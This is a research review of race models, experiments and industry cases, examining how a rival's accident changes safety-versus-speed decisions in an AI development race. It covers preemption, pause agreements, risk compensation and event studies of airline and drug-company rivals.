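In a 2022 draft they call preliminary, Stafford and colleagues add this kind of gamble to a race between two states. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or deploy any version of the technology it knows how to build.

Full deployment means using the most powerful version a state can build. Partial deployment means using a version one level less powerful, which is less likely to cause a disaster because the state understands it better. A state at level 1 has no simpler version to fall back on, so it must deploy fully or wait. A state at level 2 can deploy a version that is as powerful as the lagging rival's best but less risky. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without any danger.

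A deployment below level 3 can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. If both states deploy, the more powerful version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster.

B's accident again isn't part of the model and has to be added. Both states start at level 2, and the accident moves B down to level 1. Stafford and colleagues compare the tied position with the one where B is a level behind.

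### When B's setback makes the race safer

In one example, enmity is 0.3, A is at level 2 and B is at level 1. If full deployment has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy fully. Above 17 percent, B waits and A deploys only partially. Above about 20 percent, A waits too.

A stops above 20 percent because it expects B to behave differently after catching up. A's own partial deployment is no more dangerous above 20 percent than below it. Below 20 percent, two states at level 2 would both deploy fully, so A wants to finish before B catches up. Above 20 percent, both would deploy only partially, so a tie is less dangerous and A can wait for full mastery.

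Solving the model's equations with the same inputs gives the total chance that the race ends in disaster. Where the model has several equilibria, the table uses the safest one.

| Chance that full deployment causes a disaster | Total chance in a tie | Total chance with B behind | What the states do with B behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16% | 16% | Both deploy fully |
| 19% | 20% | 10% | A deploys partially, B waits |
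| 25% | 9% | 4% | Both wait |

At this low enmity, B's setback never makes the race noticeably more dangerous, and it halves the risk in the second and third rows. Bad news about the technology can also reduce the risk. Suppose the true chance is 19 percent but both states believe it is 15. With B behind, both deploy fully and the total chance of disaster is 20 percent. If they learn the true figure from an accident, B stops deploying, A becomes more careful, and the total falls to 10 percent.

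A partial repair is risky for the same reason. If an inquiry into B's accident led to a fix that cut the danger of full deployment from 25 to 15 percent, both states would start deploying fully and the total chance of disaster would rise from 4 to 16 percent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety findings on powerful weapons until the findings reduce the danger substantially. A fix that made full deployment almost harmless would lower the total risk even though both states would deploy fully.

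Higher enmity raises the chance of disaster that B will accept before it stops deploying. If enmity is 0.6 and the other inputs stay the same, B keeps deploying until that chance passes about 31 percent, instead of 17 percent.

### When B's setback makes the race more dangerous

A gap between rivals is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the trailing rival's technology is still good enough to win. Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases where partial deployment is fairly safe, full deployment carries a moderate risk, and knowledge advances either very slowly or very quickly. Their numerical checks suggest it holds more widely.

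Their condition depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a basic system ends the race, by victory or disaster. B's rule for gambling can take the same form. B gambles when e × (p + d) exceeds d, so its choice depends on whether its system is likely enough to end the race before A wins.

In an example using the draft's inputs, if B deploys a basic system at level 1, it has a 3 percent chance of winning in that period and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. A state at level 2 can deploy an equally powerful system with a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster. Knowledge has a 1 percent chance of advancing each period.

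| Enmity | Total chance of disaster in a tie | Total chance with B behind | What B does when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.8% | 6.7% | Waits |
| 0.9 | 6.8% | 41% | Deploys fully |

At an enmity of 0.9, B's setback raises the chance of disaster sixfold even though A is as careful as before. B could have deployed the same basic system far more safely from level 2, but it now expects to lose before it returns to that level. Stafford and colleagues add that preemption may lead A to take more risk too.

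B's fear can reverse this result. Suppose the accident also makes a disaster look worse to both states, by 15 percent of the difference between victory and disaster. That has the same effect as lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.78. B then waits, and the total chance of disaster falls from 41 percent to about 7 percent. A fairly small risk effect can outweigh the lead effect here because B's gamble was only just worth taking.

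A trailing state too weak to win also waits. In the same example, if a basic system succeeded 2 percentage points less often for either state, B would have a 1 percent chance of victory and an 11 percent chance of disaster. It would not gamble even at an enmity of 0.9, and the total chance of disaster would be about 8 percent. The most dangerous setback is therefore one after which B has little hope of winning safely but could still win by gambling.

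### Private harm and a third competitor

In an extension, Stafford and colleagues assume that the harm is private, falling mostly on the side that has the accident. One of their examples is the US military's rapid adoption of new kinds of aircraft in the Second World War, when accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. When harm is private, A no longer has a reason to deploy early just to prevent a disaster at B. The other results are similar, and a gap is still more dangerous than a tie when the laggard is capable and enmity is high.

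When B decides whether to gamble, the only harm it weighs is its own loss from a disaster it causes, and that loss is the same whether or not A suffers too. Making B bear the harm from its accidents therefore gives it no further reason to be cautious if it would have suffered that harm anyway. A ban on top of the harm would give it a further reason, and so would a fine if B still expected to be able to pay it.

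Stafford and colleagues also consider a race between three states. If enmity is low or basic systems work poorly, the safest position is one leader with two laggards. If enmity is high and basic systems work well, the safest position is a three-way tie. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest, and a race between three evenly matched developers would reach that position if an accident set one of them back.

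If a laggard is ready to gamble, outsiders could help it catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity or persuading both sides not to deploy may be more effective. Helping the laggard catch up would also be a mistake when enmity is low, because a tie is then more dangerous than a gap.

### Two states that race or pause

In the draft's model, a disaster is never more than slightly worse than losing when enmity is high. Roussel and colleagues drop that restriction. In their model, the states' choices between racing and pausing lead to one of four outcomes:

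- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, and no other outcome is stable.
- **Preemption:** both states race, and no other outcome is stable.
- **Trust:** a joint pause and a joint race are both stable.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses while the laggard races.

Four thresholds determine the outcome. Each is the lowest cost of disaster, C, at which a state prefers to pause, given what the other state does.

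| State | What the other state does | Pauses if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Pauses | W(1 − exp(−b))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 |
| Leader | Races | sW(exp(b) − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 |
| Laggard | Pauses | W(1 − exp(−b))P/(1 − s) − 1 |
| Laggard | Races | sW(exp(b) − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1 |

W is the winner's advantage, which plays the role of enmity. At W = 1, the loser gets nothing. The safety level of a racing state is s, so 1 − s is the chance that its victory ends in disaster. P is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. It equals 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. The boost a state gets from racing is b = (1 − s)/σ.

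The leader's and the laggard's thresholds are the same except that the leader's have the factor 1 − P and the laggard's have P. As the lead grows, P rises, so the leader's thresholds fall and the laggard's rise. Let W = 1, s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and C = 2.

| Lead Δ | Leader pauses if laggard does | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader does | Laggard pauses even if leader races | Outcome at C = 2 |
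|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 | Trust |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.42 | Preemption |
| 0.3 | Below 0 | Below 0 | 3.93 | 17.79 | Subversion |

When neither state has a lead, each pauses if the other does. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which gives an expected value of 0.50. Racing alone would raise a state's chance of winning to 82 percent, but its expected value would be 0.45 once the danger is included.

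If B's accident gives A a lead of 0.1, B has a 27 percent chance of winning when both states pause. Racing alone raises that chance to 62 percent, which is worth 0.34 after allowing for the danger, so B races. A would pause if B did, but it will pause alone only if C is at least 4.31. Both states therefore race, with a 15 percent chance of disaster.

At a lead of 0.3, A pauses whatever B does, and it wins 82 percent of the time even if B races. B races because that raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent, and it stops only if C reaches 3.93. The overall chance of disaster is just under 3 percent, because B's dangerous system rarely arrives first.

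### How much fear offsets the setback

A setback at B makes A more willing to pause but makes a joint pause harder to sustain, unless the accident also raises C enough. The table shows the outcome at each lead for four values of C.

| Cost C | Trust | Preemption | Safe Harmony | Subversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Below 0.03 | 0.03–0.17 | Never | Above 0.17 |
| 3 | Below 0.12 | 0.12–0.14 | Never | Above 0.14 |
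| 4 | Below 0.11 | Never | 0.11–0.33 | Above 0.33 |
| 5 | Below 0.08 | Never | Above 0.08 | Never |

When C is above about 3.1, no size of lead forces both states to race. When C is above about 4.2, B joins a pause no matter how far behind it is. When C is 5, B's setback even helps, because A becomes willing to pause alone and B then prefers to pause too. The two states therefore no longer need to trust each other.

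The accident may also change the other inputs. If it shows that nobody knows how to build the technology, σ rises and a head start matters less. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers B's threshold at a lead of 0.1 from 2.79 to 1.19, and A's threshold for pausing alone from 4.31 to 1.39. C is still 2, so both states pause. Reducing the winner's advantage to W = 0.7 also makes a joint pause stable again, because B's threshold falls to 1.65.

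If an inquiry instead reveals which method works, σ falls and B needs to fear disaster more before it will join a pause.

### Whose fear has to rise

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and list this among the model's limitations. After B's accident, the two values could easily differ, because B has the damaged power grid, the casualties and the engineers who know what went wrong, while A may have only a public report.

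Each threshold compares one state's own payoffs, so the formulas also work when each state has its own C, provided each knows how the other sees the danger. With a lead of 0.1, the formulas give these outcomes.

| | B's C is 2 | B's C is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's C is 2** | Both race | Both pause, or both race |
| **A's C is 5** | A pauses, B races | Both pause |

A joint pause requires B's fear to rise, but not A's. The outlook is therefore better than the version with a single C suggests, because the state that most needs convincing also learns the most from the accident. In the "racing to the precipice" model, too, the laggard's view of disaster limits how careful the leader can be.

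But the accident might not make B more cautious. Its government could blame a few engineers, or decide that losing the race would now be even more humiliating. If only A becomes more cautious, A pauses while B keeps racing.

### What a single choice leaves out

The model has a single move, so it cannot represent B stopping for a few months and then starting again. Suppose B's government orders it to stop, as in the blackout example, and A leads by 0.1. While the order lasts, B cannot race, and A prefers to pause as long as C is above 0.39. When the order ends, B will stay paused only if C is at least 2.79. If C is 2, both states pause for a few months and can negotiate, but the race resumes when the order ends unless they change something before then.

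The result also depends on what a pause means. In Roussel and colleagues' model, research continues with full precautions during a pause, and somebody still wins. A laggard that agrees to pause is therefore agreeing to a race it will probably lose. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a joint pause means nobody builds the technology, so each side's chance of winning a race has no effect on whether the pause is stable. After an accident, B might accept an agreement to build nothing but refuse one to continue carefully.

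A third competitor would matter too. Roussel and colleagues expect extra states to shrink the range of conditions in which a pause makes sense.

### Whether A's caution helps while B races

In the Subversion outcome, A's pause lowers the overall risk because A usually wins anyway. That may not hold once B can catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a leader and a follower six months behind it. The follower does half as well at safety research and gets most of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Less knowledge spreads as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped.

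With Gan's illustrative inputs, a race at full speed has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and keeps doing safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. But if the leader follows a rule that caps its monthly risk, the chance rises to 97 percent. The rule makes the leader's systems safer, but it slows the leader late in development, which lets a less careful follower catch up when both have very capable systems.

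These figures apply only if the first to finish can end the danger from the other. If the follower goes on to finish too, the early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent. In that case, A's caution does little to reduce the risk unless B also becomes safer.

### Why a wider gap could help an agreement

B's setback also gives A more time to respond to cheating during a joint pause. If B secretly resumes work, A must find out and restart before B overtakes it. In Gan's main example, the two countries will pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating only if B would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and learns nothing from it, would need only 4.4 months. It would have to be 11.6 months behind for an agreement to be possible at the start. An accident that put such a rival a year behind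 could make a monitored pause workable.

A longer lead may also make B less willing to sign. In the main example, each country expects to end a race with half of the control, and the agreement can last until month 18.9. If the leader expects 60 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating, and the agreement can last only until month 2.9. Gan notes that the two effects would oppose each other if a wider lead also improved the leader's prospects in a race, but his model does not link them, so it can't be used to tell which would be stronger after an accident.

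A could also offer B something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous work. Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that agree not to build bombs.

Money would not work as well as shared knowledge. A laggard that received one large payment could take it and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it, and the laggard would expect this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep to the deal. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

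When the rewards of winning are high, though, the deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. If they had been nearly level, B's accident could widen the gap enough to make a deal possible. A larger setback could leave B too weak to pressure A into offering one.

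## Experiments and simulation games

Most of the models so far assume that competitors work out their best choice from known payoffs. People may instead copy what worked for others or react to a rival without calculating anything. Researchers have studied such behaviour with evolutionary models, paid experiments and role-playing games. The paid experiments below test how people respond to danger and to a lead, but no player in them sees a rival have an accident and then decides how fast to go.

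### Strategies that spread by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that race in pairs. A developer that takes precautions needs W rounds to finish. One that skips them moves s times as fast, but with probability r it has a personal disaster and loses everything it has gained. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and some start by taking them and then copy their rival's previous move. Developers tend to adopt the strategies of those with higher average earnings.

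Suppose the final prize, B, is far larger than any income along the way. Average earnings per round are then roughly as follows.

- Two safe developers share the prize, so each earns B/2W.
- Two unsafe developers also share it but finish sooner, so each earns (1 − r)sB/2W.
- An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize and earns (1 − r)sB/W. The safe one earns almost nothing.

When r exceeds 1 − 1/s, developers are all better off if everyone is safe. But safe development spreads only if it earns more than unsafe development against a mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires r to exceed 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When r is between these thresholds, imitation spreads unsafe development even though all developers would earn more if they were all safe.

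Developers in this model have no beliefs about the danger, so news of an accident cannot affect them directly. If they did act on such beliefs, an accident that raised their estimate of the danger, r, from 70 to 80 percent would make safe behavior spread, but a rise from 40 to 70 percent would not. The model also omits the lead effect, because no strategy depends on who is ahead.

More competitors make safety harder to sustain, since one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent. Han and colleagues' formula implies that an accident removing one of the five would lower it only to 92 percent. Removing one of three would lower it from 88 to 78 percent.

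Han and colleagues also consider disasters that harm the safe rival. When the prize is large, this added harm leaves both thresholds unchanged, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. In their model, a disaster can take away a developer's gains but can't do any further harm, so the result doesn't apply to a catastrophe that is much worse than losing the race.

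The original model lets any developer meet any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead place developers in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. This changes little when all developers have the same number of neighbours, but unsafe development becomes much less common when a few have many more connections than the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence the whole population by concentrating on a small number of developers.

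### An AI race played for money

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the 2019 model, turned it into an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, position and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

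Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. The winner's prize was 100 units, worth £2, while each round paid between 0.6 and 2.4 units. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, with a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had been unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. If the players tied, they split the prize and each faced its own risk of a setback, but a player that lost the race faced none.

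Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected choices to depend on a person's general attitude to risk, which they measured by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles. The data supported neither hypothesis. They added the 10 percent group after the first participants' choices differed from the model's predictions.

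The table compares the share of unsafe choices after the first round with the expected earnings, in units, of players who make only safe or only unsafe choices.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

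At 10 percent, unsafe development earns more whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the players are in a coordination game. To maximize expected earnings, a player at 60 percent should be unsafe if it thinks there is more than a 32 percent chance that its rival will be, while at 90 percent that threshold rises to 97 percent. People who cared only about expected earnings should therefore have been much more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but the average participant was not.

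The 60 and 90 percent groups barely differed (0.03 standard deviations). The 10 percent group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. That difference is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, sex, age and risk attitude. About 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent group were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

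These results suggest that the risk effect may be weaker than the formal models imply. If people barely respond when a stated risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, a developer may not respond much to a higher estimate after a rival's accident. However, the experiment compared different people who each knew one fixed risk from the start, so it didn't test how people respond when their estimate changes during a race. The computer also decided on setbacks only after the last round, so no player could react to one. A real accident might affect people more than a stated percentage does.

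The harm was also private, and losing the race gave complete protection from it. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that when the maximum risk is high, a player can do better by deliberately staying half a step behind an unsafe rival. Losing the race would not protect a developer from a shared catastrophe.

### The rival's last move and the size of the lead

After their hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The strongest was that players tended to match their rival. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. Players who had been unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to be unsafe later.

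Some of the matching may have occurred because both players in a pair were aggressive from the start, rather than because one reacted to the other. In the main regression, players who had just been safe had about 1.8 times the odds of making an unsafe move if their rival had just made one. In the regression planned before the experiment, which gives each pair its own baseline, the ratio was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

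The effect of a lead depended on what both players had just done. The figures below are sums of coefficients from the most complete regression.

| Previous round | Change in a player's odds of being unsafe for each extra step it is ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | Down 26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | Down 7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | Up 19% |
| Both unsafe | Up 23% |

The conclusion that falling behind makes people less careful comes mainly from the first row. That result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Rounds in which both players had just been safe were also a minority, because participants chose unsafe development more than half the time. In a simpler regression that averages over all four cases, leaders instead tend to take slightly more risk.

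Cause and effect are hard to separate here. Unsafe development moves a player further, so habitually unsafe players tend to end up ahead. This could make leaders look reckless even if having a lead makes people more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as the effect of one round's choices on the next.

Suppose B's accident costs it two steps and each player would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development. If both had been developing safely, the coefficients imply that A's chance falls to 36 percent and B's rises to 64 percent. If both had been developing unsafely, A's chance rises to 60 percent and B's falls to 40 percent. This example goes beyond what the experiment tested, since the gap between players could change by only half a step per round and no player ever moved backward. Still, the evidence for a cautious leader comes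 from pairs that were already developing safely. A serious accident seems more likely when both rivals are developing unsafely, and the experiment provides no evidence that the leader would slow down in that case.

The matching pattern suggests that B's response to its accident could matter more than how far B falls behind. A may copy B's caution if B stops, or take similar risks if an inquiry shows that B was careless.

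To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han extended the 2019 model with a fourth strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. The new model reproduces the main difference between the groups, but its best fit requires a lot of random behaviour. With the fitted values, a player comparing two strategies chooses the better one only 62 percent of the time, even when it earns 50 units more, which is half the prize. The match between model and data is therefore weak evidence that participants followed these strategies.

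### Patent races in the laboratory

Patent-race experiments directly test whether a leader eases off when its lead grows, though they include no accidents or safety choices. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), each player chooses no, low or high effort in every period. High effort brings twice as much progress as low effort but costs more than three times as much. If both players invest, each also gains a point from the other's work.

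In the theory behind the experiment, two players who are level both choose high effort. Once one is at least two points ahead, the leader drops to low effort and the other stops. Under this theory, A would halve its effort if an accident put B two points behind. The average efforts Kassab and Xie observed were in the predicted order. Players also came closer to the predicted behaviour in the second half of each session, which suggests that they learned from experience. Each person played ten races, whereas AI developers may get only one.

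The experiment does not show how a leader reacts to a rival's loss. Players never lose knowledge they have gained, so a lead can grow only when one player invests more than the other. A leader might ease off if its rival appears to have given up, but keep going if the rival is trying to recover from an accident.

David Zizzo's earlier test of the Harris and Vickers model gives less reason to expect leaders to ease off. Investment mostly did not respond to the gap between players as the model predicted. Players who were level invested more as they neared the end, but so did players in general. If AI developers behave the same way, a leader close to its goal might keep up its effort however far an accident sets its rival back.

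Kassab and Xie also summarise three related experiments. In one by Silipo (2005), players could choose to research together. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. An accident that opens a gap between two level developers could therefore make cooperation less likely, especially late in a race. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger competition made level firms invest more and those behind invest less. Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) found that players responded less to changes in a race's parameters than the theory predicted, much as the AI race players barely responded to a higher risk.

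### Risk-taking in tournaments

Effort is different from risk, since a laggard could spend less on research overall and still put its remaining resources into a dangerous shortcut. Experiments on tournaments, where rewards depend on rank, measure risk-taking more directly. In their review of these experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han report that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win, when risk-taking improves their relative performance, and when the winner takes more of the reward.

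These findings support the theory that a laggard gambles when it would otherwise lose, so B may gamble after an accident makes it less likely to win. They also suggest that dividing the rewards more evenly would make gambling less tempting. But the results vary with the rules of the contest, a competitor's relative standing and whether it has won or lost before. The experiments also rarely involve a repeated race in which risky choices both speed up progress and increase the danger, which is why Fernández Domingos and Han designed their own.

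### Simulation games

Simulation games include features that laboratory races leave out, such as negotiation, espionage, public opinion and military pressure. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that began in 2018, players act as governments and as AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It reports that players often reached international agreements, though these were often fragile, and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development.

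This fits the idea that an accident can make an agreement possible without making it last. But the findings are the judgements of the game's three lead facilitators, which an independent party collected in a structured way. They don't compare counts of what players did after an accident with counts from similar games without one. A crisis can also change many things at once, including who is ahead, what players know about the danger and which deals are on offer, so the games can't separate the risk effect from the lead effect.

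Georgia Tech describes a workshop simulation in which the player representing OpenAI took advantage of escalating tensions over Taiwan to push for lucrative military contracts. That crisis was not an accident at a rival, and one player's choice is weak evidence of what companies usually do. The example is still useful because the formal models let a developer choose only between speed and safety, whereas a real company could respond to an emergency by looking for new customers.

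Governments may respond differently from developers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a crisis that AI had made possible. These participants are much closer to real decision-makers than people recruited online. But Shamir and colleagues designed the exercises to help officials engage with AI risks, not to measure how an accident changes a race.

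Simulation games are best at revealing options that a model has overlooked. They are much weaker evidence of how often people would choose those options. Players know that nobody will be hurt, and they may take risks to make the game more interesting or act cautiously because others are watching. The organisers typically decide how bad an accident is and what everyone learns from it, which are among the things researchers most want to know.

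A small change to the AI race experiment would test the two effects much more directly. The computer could cause an accident halfway through some races before play continues. In one group, the accident would set the rival back two steps but teach the players nothing about the danger. In a second, the players would learn that the danger was greater than they had thought, but nobody would be set back. A third group would experience both effects, and a fourth would have no accident. Comparing randomly assigned pairs across the groups would show how much each effect changed the leader's and the laggard's choices. Adding a disaster that cost both players their earnings would show whether shared harm changes the result.

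## Rivals' accidents in aviation, drug development and the space race

Airlines, drug companies and space agencies have all seen a competitor fail with money or lives at stake. In aviation and drug development, failures are common enough for researchers to separate what competitors learn from a rival's failure and how much they gain by it. The space race offers only a few failures to study, but its competitors wanted a prize that only one could win.

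### Airlines after a competitor's crash

Economists measure the effect of a crash with event studies, which compare a company's share price with the price expected without the news. If an airline's shares normally move with the market but fall 1 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, the abnormal return is −2 percent. This is an estimate of how much investors think the news has changed the company's future profits.

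A crash can affect other airlines in opposite ways. Passengers may switch from the airline that crashed to a competitor, but they may also become afraid to fly at all, which hurts the whole industry. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated the two by measuring how much each airline's market overlapped with that of the crash airline. Switching should mainly help direct competitors, while fear should also hurt airlines that have no passengers in common with the crash airline. The relationship they tested has the form

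abnormal return = a + b × overlap,

where a is the spillover of fear to every airline and b is the gain from switching. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a is −1 percent and b is 3 percent. An airline with no overlap loses 1 percent, one with an overlap of a third breaks even, and one that competes for all the same passengers gains 2 percent. The average across all these airlines could be close to zero even though the crash affected most of them.

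Bosch and colleagues studied crashes from 1978 to 1996 and found both switching and a negative spillover. Shares in the airlines that crashed fell 1.17 percent on the day and 2.67 percent over the first three trading days, according to a summary of the study's 22 crashes in *From Airplane Crash to Stock Price Crash* (Spruit, 2016). The spillover may reflect more than passengers' fear, because investors may also expect stricter regulation and higher insurance premiums for every airline, as noted in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025).

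The number of deaths helps determine which effect is larger. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rivals' shares rise after minor crashes and fall after major ones. Spruit reports these figures from the study's 113 crashes.

| Deaths in the crash | Rivals' total abnormal return | Period after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | +1.25% | 25 days |
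| 10 to 99 | −0.52% to −1.38% | 2 to 25 days |
| More than 100 | −1.01% | 1 day |
| More than 100 | −0.77% | 4 days |

On average across all the crashes, rivals' shares did not move on the day and were down only 0.24 percent two days later, but these averages hide large differences between cases.

If AI developers are similar, a minor accident at B would make A's business more valuable, while a major one would make the whole industry less valuable. But that loss of value would not necessarily make developers more careful. In the "racing to the precipice" model, the leader takes no extra care if the values of winning and losing fall by the same proportion.

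Share prices also don't show how other airlines responded to a crash. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety* examines this using fares and passenger numbers from 1984 to 1997. Large airlines did not start price wars against large rivals that had crashed, which the paper interprets as a sign of deliberate mutual restraint. Small airlines raised their fares after a crash at a small rival, perhaps because they expected its passengers to pay more for an airline that seemed safer. After a crash at a large airline, its passengers did not switch to other large airlines, and small airlines lost passengers.

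These results are hard to reconcile with the switching that Bosch and colleagues inferred from share prices. Investors may have expected more switching than took place, or the two methods may have captured different groups of airlines. For AI, the large airlines' restraint is the more interesting finding, because it suggests that companies do not always take advantage of a weakened rival. However, airlines compete on the same routes repeatedly and may need the same restraint from their rivals later. A developer that expects to win the race outright has less reason to expect that it will need such restraint.

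### Boeing's rivals and Boeing's customers

Problems at the aircraft manufacturer Boeing in the first half of 2024 offer another way to separate learning from competition. The European manufacturer Airbus competes with Boeing and builds its own aircraft, while many airlines fly Boeing's aircraft but do not compete with it. If investors thought the problems were specific to Boeing, Airbus should have gained and these airlines should have lost.

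Cró and colleagues studied eight events, none of them fatal. The first was on January 5, when a door panel tore off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. Another was the publication of an official report on Boeing in February. The table gives the average abnormal returns, starting the day before each event.

| Companies | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.69% | −6.30% |
| Airbus | +2.11% | +3.86% |
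| Embraer, a Brazilian manufacturer | +2.50% | +3.64% |
| Airlines | −0.48% | −0.80% |

The airlines' average loss is not statistically significant, but airlines with a large share of Boeing aircraft lost value, while those with a small share gained. Low-cost airlines lost value on average, although Wizz Air and easyJet, which fly only Airbus aircraft, gained.

The eight events probably provide less evidence than eight independent events would. Three took place on March 7, 8 and 11, and the three-day periods for all three include March 8, so the averages count some of the same price movements more than once. Cró and colleagues adjust their significance tests for this overlap.

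Airbus gained partly because the problems seemed specific to Boeing. An audit of 737 Max production found 33 failures in 89 tests, which pointed to Boeing's own factories. An accident at a careless company is weak evidence of danger at a careful one. AI developers also compete with each other, but they use similar methods. After one developer's accident, a rival could gain customers as Airbus did and still have the same flaw, as an airline with a fleet of Boeings would.

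The accidents in all these cases did little direct harm to rivals. A crash kills people aboard one airline's aircraft, and competing airlines suffer only through lost bookings, regulation and insurance costs. A careful airline can also protect its own passengers whatever its rivals do. In a race with shared catastrophic risk, one developer's precautions would not protect it from a disaster caused by another.

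### Drug companies after a competitor's failed trial

Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) examines companies' decisions rather than share prices, which measure investors' expectations. It follows 10,639 drug projects, each testing one drug for one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works, and about 16 percent of the projects that start it reach approval in the United States.

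When a competitor gives up on a drug, the companies still in the race have a better chance of dominating the market. But if their own drugs work in the same way, they also have reason to expect them to fail. Krieger separated these effects by classifying each failure according to what it shared with a company's own project. Two projects share a market if they treat the same disease, and a technology if they act on the same biological target in the same way, for example by blocking the same enzyme.

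A failure mainly reduces competition when it occurs in the same market with a different technology, and mainly provides information when it occurs in a different market with the same technology. Krieger compared projects in the two quarters after news of such a failure with projects of the same age and for the same disease that had no recent news of one.

| What the failed project had in common | Main effect | Change in the rate at which companies closed their own projects |
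|---|---|---|
| Market only | Less competition | No significant change |
| Technology only | Learning | Up 17% |
| Market and technology | Both | Up 109% |

Companies close about 1.2 percent of projects in an average quarter, so an increase of 109 percent would bring that to about 2.5 percent. If the separate effects of market and technology added up, Krieger's coefficients would imply an increase of only about 12 percent when a failed project shared both. The actual increase is much larger, probably because a failure in the same disease is far better evidence about a drug's prospects. Patients with different diseases may respond differently to a drug or tolerate different side effects. Krieger adds that companies may also be more likely to notice such failures.

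Learning therefore had a much larger effect than reduced competition. In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that epacadostat, a cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing that failure. Bristol-Myers Squibb, which had acquired its IDO drug in a deal worth $1.25 billion, ended three trials.

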